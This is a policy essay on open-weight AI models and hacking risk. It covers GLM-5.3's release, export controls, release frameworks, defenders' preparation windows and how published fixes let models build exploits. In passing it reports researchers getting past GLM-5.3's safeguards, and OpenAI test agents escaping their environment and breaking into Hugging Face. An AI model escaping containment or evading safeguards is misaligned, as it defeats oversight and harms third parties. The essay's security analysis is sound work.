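The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.ai, covers how well society can cope with the harm, which DeepSeek's levels leave out. The framework divides the problem into four parts.

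- Deployment environment (E) covers where people run the model and who oversees them. With open weights, that can be almost anywhere, with no oversight at all.
- Threat source (T) covers who or what might cause harm. It ranges from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to the developer's.
- Enabling capability (C) is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, which may be far more than it does as released.
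- Societal resilience (R) covers defences outside the model, from network security to teaching people to recognise misinformation.

The first three determine exposure, and the fourth sets how much exposure is acceptable. A release crosses the threshold when exposure outpaces what society can absorb:

exposure from E, T and C > R

The same model can therefore be too dangerous in one year and acceptable in another. GLM-5.3 took at least 12 hours to turn a Firefox fix into an attack. If every copy of Firefox updated itself within an hour, that attack would come too late, even though the model would be just as capable.

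The framework sorts releases into three zones. Developers can release a model in full under the green zone only if even maliciously altered versions would pose a broadly acceptable risk. They should restrict or stage releases in the yellow zone and suspend those in the red zone. Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful approach. But Z.ai, which helped write the framework, eventually published the full weights of a model that could build complete exploits and had weak safeguards. That model does not seem to have met the green-zone standard.

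DeepSeek drew its red lines from a related framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, its red-line analysis considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. If that list is complete, it leaves out societal resilience, and a change in society's defences would not change how strict DeepSeek's rules are. Its levels are easier to apply, though, because a company can test two models side by side. Exposure and resilience have no common unit, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a calculation.

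Anyone making that judgement has to decide whose resilience counts, because a developer cannot release weights only to countries with good defences. A well-protected bank may withstand attacks made with a model that could still help someone shut down a small hospital on another continent. Using average resilience would hide that danger, while using the resilience of the weakest target might rule out almost every release. The framework also relies on an assessment of resilience at the time of release, but people can keep finding new ways to use the weights for years.

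Comparing exposure with resilience does not by itself stop risk from building up slowly either. Suppose a society can absorb 100 units of harm a year and existing models already cause 97. A new model that adds 5 would take the total to 102. A developer that compared only those 5 units with the limit would approve the release, so developers have to count the harm from existing models too. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether growing capabilities should change the threshold for release. A single company would struggle to estimate the total, because it cannot see how people use its own open weights or anyone else's.

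If existing models already caused 110 units of harm, blocking a near-copy that added no further harm would not bring the total back below 100. Nobody can recall the older weights, so the society would have to reduce the harm people can do with them or become able to absorb more.

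## Whether the release of dangerous weights can be restricted

The fifth premise is that no available restriction will reliably stop every release of dangerous weights. This has been true so far, mostly because the governments that could stop releases have chosen not to. Few companies can train a model near the frontier, and they depend on chips and on states that can shut them down. But a restriction has to work everywhere, because attackers need only one release.

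### Who would have to hold back

Since June 2026, the strongest open-weight models for hacking, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, have all come from Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Both companies are Chinese, so one government could stop them from releasing weights. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could do so, through the law or by other means.

The US government can act quickly to restrict a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. The restrictions later ended. The same licence requirement would not have stopped people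 from using a model they had already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which for any particular model means acting before its weights are published.

GLM-5.3 weakens the argument that only a few rich companies matter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made the model solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. By Z.ai's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public under a licence that allows anyone to alter them, so another company with similar skills could in principle have done the same. It would have needed many training environments, but probably far less money than a frontier model costs. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model from the public may therefore have to restrict the weaker model it could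 be built from.

### One release is enough

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months later. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anthropic's restriction delayed wider access to this level of hacking ability, but it could not stop Z.ai from releasing its own model.

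Suppose that six developers each have an equally dangerous model, and that each withholds it with probability 0.9. If they decide independently:

chance that all six withhold = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If six developers each independently have a 90% chance of withholding dangerous weights, there is a 47% chance that at least one publishes. For a 90% chance that all six withhold, each would need to withhold with a probability of about 98%. As the cost of matching a given ability falls, more developers reach it. With twelve developers at 90% each, the chance that all withhold is only 28%.

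Real developers do not decide independently, because they share governments, watch each other and compete for the same users. The table shows how much this matters. The last column gives the average time until one of the six publishes, assuming they face a similar decision every six months with the same odds. If p is the chance that all six withhold, that time is 6 × p ÷ (1 − p) months.

| How the six developers decide | Chance that all withhold | Average delay |
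|---|---|---|
| One rule covers all six, and holds with probability 0.9 | 90% | 54 months |
| One such rule covers four, and the other two decide alone | 73% | 16 months |
| All six decide alone | 53% | 7 months |
| Each publishes only when the others hold back | 40% | 4 months |
| Rivalry lowers each developer's probability to 0.8, and all decide alone | 26% | 2 months |

A shared rule helps because it makes several developers act as one, which leaves fewer separate chances of failure. Developers copying each other's caution has a similar effect. But when everyone else holds back, a developer can win users by being the only one to publish. If six developers each have a 10% chance of publishing and no two ever both publish, the chance that nobody publishes is 40%. Imitation can also make every developer less careful. A company that expects a rival to publish soon may see no reason to wait,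 and its own 90% chance of holding back falls.

These probabilities are invented, and a rule that survives one decision is more likely to survive the next, which would lengthen the delays. Still, a common rule with a one-in-ten chance of failing is far more effective than six careful companies that each have the same chance of failing. Restriction therefore depends less on how responsible the average developer is than on how many developers one rule can cover.

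### Z.ai's two-week hold

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Customers could use it through the company's own service, but Z.ai withheld the weights while selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments. According to the model card, GLM-5.3's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

A year earlier, OpenAI had also delayed an open-weight model over safety concerns. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a governance researcher at Concordia AI who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly cite safety as the reason for such a delay. This is some progress, because a company that has delayed a release over safety has accepted that some weights should not be released immediately.

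The hold did little to make the published model safer. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training came with the download, and Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time in September. Z.ai also released the weights of the smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people would change or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Any benefit of the two-week hold therefore came from what the partners fixed during it.

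Z.ai also changed the licence, from the permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.2 to a custom licence for GLM-5.3, according to its model page. Custom terms can influence a hosting company that has a reputation and assets to lose, but they won't deter a criminal who has a private copy.

### Giving weights only to approved people

A developer could give the weights only to some people instead of delaying publication for everyone. Özcan and colleagues propose that how open a model is should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay open. If a model was above a danger threshold but still had clear scientific value, its developer would check researchers' credentials before letting them download the weights. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government safety institutes would help set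 the thresholds and test methods.

The proposal's checks are based on those used by medical databases such as UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health data. But a leaked health record harms the people it describes, while one leaked copy of a model can supply every attacker in the world. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

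The risk of a leak also grows as more institutions join the scheme. If 200 institutions hold copies and each has a 1% chance of leaking one in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights stay in one place. They could give scientists much of what they need, including access to the model's internals if the developer allows it. But as far as misuse is concerned, a sandboxed model is a closed model, because its users never hold the weights, and somebody has to pay to run it for years.

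Even a perfect scheme would bind only the developers that joined it. In a 2025 example from Özcan and colleagues, Anthropic had flagged that Claude Opus 4 might raise the risk of chemical and biological weapons, and kept it closed. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to test whether it was.

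### China's draft export rules

A government can impose the common rule that companies lack. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Models with at least two trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could require an export licence, as Chan reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both meet the size threshold. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

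China's revised export rules would require Chinese companies to get permission before publishing their largest new models (HardverFokusz, *Kína szigorítja az AI-technológiák exportját*, 2026), but permission would be easy to get. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's explanation of what the rules would cover.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
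|---|---|
| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the company applies |
| Installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Lets foreigners use it through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | No licence |

Under these terms, a company could more easily give a model to everyone in the world than install it for one foreign customer. That makes sense if the aim is to control who profits from Chinese technology and to keep valuable techniques at home, but much less sense if the aim is to keep hacking tools from criminals.

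The size limit is also a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well under the two-trillion limit, and was the leading open-weight model for hacking when it came out. The entries on malicious code and software flaws could restrict such models, depending on how officials read them. Publishing a general-purpose model that writes exploits would be illegal if it counts as malicious-code technology, but it would probably get the automatic licence if it counts only as technology for finding flaws.

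Some of the rules took effect at once. According to the official notice in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), comments were open until 15 November, but in the meantime companies had to register before licensing any listed technology for use abroad. On the form, they must state the recipient, the destination and the intended use, which is easier to do for a sale than for a file anyone can download.

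On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the interim rules were in force. AISI has since found the model comparable to Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks. The new system therefore did not prevent the release that mattered most for hacking that autumn.

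The draft could still matter later, because it would require a licence for each release and give officials advance notice. Even if a ministry granted licences automatically at first, it could then start examining applications more closely without having to build a system for receiving them.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders have endorsed both openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, then for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension and compares it with China's main regulation on generative AI, which puts equal emphasis on development and security. The commerce ministry cited both aims in explaining its October draft. It warned that non-state groups could obtain malicious-code tools and endanger "the common security of humanity", and said it wanted to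 support open-source development.

Webster notes that open releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attracted talent and investment to the country's start-ups, and undercut expensive American rivals. Publishing weights also suits a company that is short of chips, because users can supply their own computing power.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, since the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to end it, though they had not changed the policy by August. Chinese rules on AI deal mostly with political content and social stability, according to The Next Web.

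Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, also thinks the balance could shift. In Shen's *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (2026), he says that China may decide, as the United States did with Mythos, that some models are too dangerous to release. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites analysts who say that the new export control list won't obstruct international exchange. A state newspaper would be unlikely to print the opposite, but the generous terms for open source support the analysts' claim.

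Chan also reports that China and the United States have made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The system would not restrict the release of weights, but if a serious attack with an open-weight model hit both countries, officials could use it to start discussing a common rule. Such a rule would improve the odds in the six-developer example more than any company's policy would.

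### American and European rules

The United States has been stricter with closed models than with open ones. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on advanced chips and some closed weights, but *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

An executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which companies submit powerful models for government testing before release. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to people familiar with it cited in Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett also reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), after officials met technology companies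 on 4 August. An American developer that sells access to a dangerous model would therefore be expected to have it tested, while one that gives the same model away would not. This is backwards if the purpose is to prevent misuse, because a developer that sells access can still fix a mistake after release.

The framework is hard to judge in detail because it was still unpublished in October, and Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), also from October, called it a licensing system in practice. The tests are voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky.

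Some US officials also suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Companies campaigned against the idea. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the companies that a ban would be terrible, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A ban would do little about crime, because attackers would keep the Chinese models on their machines while law-abiding American companies lost the use of them.

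American courts could limit the government's power to restrict the release of weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and argues that any licensing system should include protections for free speech either way. If courts decide that weights are speech, a rule requiring permission to publish them would be much harder to defend.

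The European Union's AI Act comes closer to treating open and closed models alike. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act calls for safeguards and clear documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor open weights afterward. The French company Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

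The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and the Act lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, only a restriction could have much effect, and only if the Commission acted before publication. European law can also deter a company that wants European customers, but a Chinese developer that cares little about that market could publish its weights anyway, and Europeans could download them.

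### Chips and distillation

Controls on chips do not need a developer's cooperation, and they take effect before a dangerous model exists. US-led restrictions keep the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines from China. In November 2026, a US rule extended these restrictions to large chip rentals abroad, which is one reason Z.ai's next large model may be late. HardverFokusz reports that Taiwan has made exporting advanced chips and servers to China a punishable offence as part of an agreement with the United States.

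Controls on chips slow down everything a company does, including work on harmless models and on safety. They also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to publish weights, since a company with too few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. They are less effective against models like GLM-5.3, which gained its hacking skill through fine-tuning. That probably took much less computing than training the original model, so a government might have to cut a company's chip supply very deeply to prevent similar fine-tuning.

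Blocking distillation is up to the developers of closed models, who can hide their models' reasoning and ban accounts that copy answers in bulk. As with the six developers, a single failure is enough, because a copier needs only one strong model. If four strong closed models each independently resist copying with probability 0.9, the chance that all four do is only 66%. Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's models in this way.

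Both instruments delay the development of dangerous models, and they can be worth using for that reason. But neither prevents anyone from publishing a finished model. They work best combined with a rule on release, because a company that receives fewer chips still decides whether to release the models it makes.

### What restriction would cost

Restrictions on release would also take useful models away from people who defend computer networks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and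 thinks that nobody should publish dangerous capabilities. He points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders need models that don't refuse, but open weights are not the only way to supply them. A closed developer could offer a less restricted version to people it has checked, as Z.ai did with its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3. This works only if the check is fast enough for a victim in the middle of an attack, and the arrangement favours large organisations that the developer already knows. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not be known to the developer.

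Whoever decides which users are approved also gains power over everyone else. In July 2026, the Trump administration began telling AI companies which organisations could use their newest models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Foreign customers had already lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without warning in June. A hospital in Brazil that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can't lose access this way. Özcan and colleagues concede that a strict safety policy could leave most of the world without the most capable models.

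Farahany reports the argument that some calls for regulation may protect profits more than the public, and that governments should collect evidence before they restrict open weights. The case for waiting is weaker now that GLM-5.3 has shown what a downloadable model can do, but the argument is still a good reason to limit any rule to models that can demonstrably build exploits or help with weapons. Researchers would then lose access to a few models instead of most. China's two-trillion-parameter limit could catch a harmless large model and miss a dangerous smaller one, so a narrow rule would have to rely on tests for dangerous abilities. These tests would have to be run, and repeated after fine-tuning, before the developer publishes the weights.

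## What defenders can do before open models catch up

If restrictions can only delay the release of dangerous weights, their value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. In April 2026, Mozilla used early access to a closed model to fix hundreds of flaws in its Firefox browser. But by November, open-source projects had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and owners of equipment that never gets updates could hardly use the time. Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was.

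### The preparation window

The preparation window is the period in which defenders can use a capability before attackers can obtain it without safeguards. The idea goes back to Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still strengthen their defences. To defend against hacking, she suggested teaching operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face, and building the newest models' skills into widely used security software before attackers gain those skills.

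Toner's buffer starts when someone can clearly forecast a capability, while the preparation window starts only when defenders can use that capability. We can calculate the window from two dates. Measured in months, L is the lag, a is the time before defenders get access to the closed model that first has the capability, and D is the time they then need to act.

preparation window = L − a

exposed period = max(0, a + D − L)

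The second formula gives zero if the defender finishes before the open-weight model arrives. The table assumes access after one month and uses AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, so the window is three to six months.

| Defender | a | D | Exposed if L = 4 | Exposed if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has early access and acts quickly | 1 | 2 | 0 months | 0 months |
| Has early access but acts slowly | 1 | 12 | 9 months | 6 months |
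| Acts quickly but has to wait for the open-weight model | 4 or 7 | 2 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Cannot update its equipment | any | no end | Until it replaces the equipment | Until it replaces the equipment |

A shorter lag hurts slow defenders most. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. With that lag, the defender who needs a year would have been exposed for three to seven months instead of six to nine. The quick defender with early access would have been safe with either lag.

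Slow defenders can compensate by starting before they have access to the model. A defender that needs 12 months would have to start five to eight months before any closed model reached the capability to finish before open models catch up. That is realistic for work that doesn't require the model, such as replacing old machines. The need to start early is one reason Toner wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

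Some people have argued to Toner that defenders will always be ahead, because they can use the newest model against attackers who have older ones. She thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. A better model can help defenders find a flaw faster, but a hospital still has to install the fix.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every attacker gains the capability on the day an open-weight model reaches it. Some attackers have it sooner, through stolen accounts or their own expertise, and others have to wait for a model that is more reliable than the first one to succeed. Toner also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. A window could then close without a new release.

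It also depends on defenders finishing their work. But programmers keep adding code with new flaws, and AI companies keep training stronger models. Suppose closed models reach a new level of hacking ability every four months, and an organisation takes 12 months to prepare for each. The organisation will always be preparing for three levels at once, and will be exposed to at least one of them nearly all the time.

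Fixing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Large programs contain so many flaws that attackers and defenders could in principle search for years without finding the same ones, but some evidence suggests that searches overlap. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that several of the flaws Anthropic reported had apparently been fixed before its report. One was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Another company, AISLE, had found that flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. If attackers' searches overlap with defenders' in the same way, fixing flaws early removes some of the attackers' best opportunities.

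Finally, the length of the exposed period is a poor predictor of the damage. A hospital may lose more in one exposed month than a shop loses in nine. Measures such as offline backups also reduce the damage without shortening the period.

### Firefox and Project Glasswing

In March 2026, defenders had an advantage that didn't depend on restricted access, because Claude Opus 4.6 was better at finding software flaws than exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. The researchers then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to get the model to exploit what it had found. It succeeded with only two flaws, and only in a test environment without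 some of the browser's normal protections.

A model that can find flaws but rarely exploit them is much more useful to defenders than to attackers. Ben Asher and colleagues doubted that this advantage would last long and urged developers to use the time. Within weeks, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could both find flaws and exploit them.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's update of 22 May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

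The most detailed public figures come from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May.

| Period | Security flaws fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 to 30 a month |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Mythos Preview found 271 of the April flaws while Mozilla was preparing a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. Outsiders reported another 41 flaws. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other models and older methods. In all, Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the April flaws.

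The jump came partly from a system Mozilla had built after receiving Anthropic's first reports in February. The system gives a model one file at a time, asks it to find a flaw and requires a test that triggers the flaw as proof. Earlier attempts with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had raised too many false alarms to be useful. The new system already worked with Opus 4.6, so when Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it only had to switch models. This preparation shortened D in the formula before the window had opened.

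Mozilla also had more people available than most software projects could assign. More than 100 contributed code, while others sorted reports, checked fixes and managed releases.

These figures show how much Mozilla fixed but not how much safer Firefox became. Mozilla gives a flaw a high rating based on how the program crashes, without checking whether an attacker could exploit it. An attacker also usually needs several flaws to take over the browser. Mozilla says it has not found every flaw.

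Mozilla also benefited from an earlier change to Firefox's design, meant to block a whole type of attack instead of fixing each case separately. Its records show that Mythos Preview tried that type of attack many times and failed. Changes like this protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they depend less on defenders finding and fixing flaws before open-weight models catch up.

Defenders had between four and five months before this level of hacking ability became available in an open-weight model. That period began in April and ended on 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after a two-week hold. A month later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start but that comparable models "have now arrived".

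### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Many programs, including commercial ones, depend on open-source code that a few volunteers maintain. Anthropic used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the results for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published figures for 2 November.

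| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, but the number still unfixed tripled. Maintainers fixed about 100 a month over this period. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

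The true position is probably better than that. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss those fixes. Many of the reports were also recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, and some of those may be wrong, but outside security firms confirmed 94% of the models' findings that they checked.

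A shortage of people is the bottleneck at several stages. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them, partly because it lacked the capacity to report them all. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. More early access would do little to help volunteers who already have more reports than they can read.

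AI models can both find and fix software flaws, but they are worse at fixing them. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on fixing six serious and complicated flaws. A fix counted as successful if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place.

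Simpler flaws may be easier to fix, and a company working on its own code can move faster than a volunteer who has to coordinate with an outside reporter. Anthropic says that businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those fixes would have met the stricter standard of Mierczuk and colleagues. Until models reliably meet that standard, AI will shorten the search for flaws much more than it shortens D.

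The backlog kept growing in the autumn, when so many critical flaws became public that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert says emergency response teams were strained, but sees this as a sign the system was working, because more people were trying to fix the internet's software.

### How a published fix helps attackers

Software companies usually publish a fix before all their users have installed it, and this delay is called the patch gap. During it, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong with the old version. This is much easier than searching millions of lines for an unknown flaw, so a weaker model may be able to do it. Publishing a fix can therefore shorten the preparation window, because attackers no longer need an open-weight model that could have found the flaw without the fix.

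The Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues produced with GLM-5.3 relied on this gap. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 each version of the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users and let it run unattended for up to 48 hours. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), so the model had to identify which ones concerned security.

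GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in as little as 12 hours and for about $1,000 each. A real attacker could have used the same access to steal saved passwords.

That price excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and building a realistic environment. That is about $17,000 for each of six versions. A first attacker might have to pay some of this, but could then reuse the set-up for every later release.

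No company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers described it as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Their failure against Chrome is only weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because they did not try more elaborate instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

The result is especially worrying because Firefox should have been one of the hardest targets. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, a large team and a system for finding flaws, and the browser updates itself. But GLM-5.3 found the undisclosed flaw it needed in every attempt on the most recent versions. Either Mozilla had missed that flaw in the spring or the flaw had entered the code since.

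In earlier years, attackers were usually too slow to make much use of the patch gap. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite an analysis from 2020 in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from publication to release was 19 days. If g is the number of days before users receive a fix and x the number of days an attacker needs to exploit it, then:

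days exposed = max(0, g − x)

| Situation | g | x | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox in early 2026, attacker needs a month | 19 | 30 | 0 |
| Firefox in early 2026, attacker as fast as GLM-5.3 | 19 | 0.5 to 2 | 17 to 18.5 |
| Every fix released within a week, attacker as fast as GLM-5.3 | 7 | 0.5 to 2 | 5 to 6.5 |

Mozilla and Google have moved to weekly browser updates, which removes much, but not all, of the exposure. Users who put off restarting their browser stay exposed for longer.

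Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. But secrecy has become harder to rely on. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before its fix was public, with only a rough idea of what it concerned. In October, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, leaked before the fix was ready. Ezra and Zhang (2026) report in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out.

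Keeping source code secret offers only limited protection. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the old and new versions of Windows components as Microsoft ships them, without the source code. Working from 21 fixes, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No one has published a similar test with an open-weight model, but Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow as those models improve.

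Secrecy also hurts other defenders. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. In May it published a small sample early because it wanted other developers to see what the new models could find and start looking for flaws in their own code.

### Organisations that cannot update in time

A software fix protects users only after they install it. Xiao and colleagues describe a Microsoft service that manages updates for large organisations. The service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11, which they consider fast. KIberblick notes that routers and phones often wait weeks or months for updates.

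Medical devices and industrial controls take even longer to patch. A hospital may be able to update a scanner only during planned maintenance or when the manufacturer supplies approved software. A power company can't casually restart a control system that must run continuously. jyn.dev argues that installing fixes has therefore become harder than finding flaws, and notes that a fix for the newest Linux doesn't help a power grid running Windows Server 2012.

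Delaying the release of an open-weight model only postpones the risk to equipment that no one will ever update. Repairing a flaw in a current product can even increase that risk, because attackers can study the fix and look for the same flaw in older products that the manufacturer no longer supports. Owners can then only replace the older equipment or disconnect it from the internet, and both cost money.

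Small organisations often have suitable updates available but lack the staff to install them. On 31 August, someone used several hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices, four days after its maker disclosed two flaws in it. Ezra and Zhang, writing for the investment firm a16z, report that the agents went from an empty workspace to their first break-in in under four hours. The attacker compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so the campaign is also some of the most direct evidence that criminals use such models.

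A four-day deadline is reasonable for a company with a security team, but a school whose only technician visits once a week could miss it just by keeping to its normal schedule. jyn.dev recommends public money, especially for local governments and hospitals, because they are unlikely to find funding elsewhere. It notes that the existing US order on the subject is voluntary and provides no funding.

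### Whether early access favours large firms

Critics can object that restricted access gives the best defences to companies that need the least help. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first Glasswing partners, while their rivals had to wait. An organisation that gets the capability only when the open-weight model arrives has *a* = *L* in the formula, so it is exposed for the whole time it needs to act.

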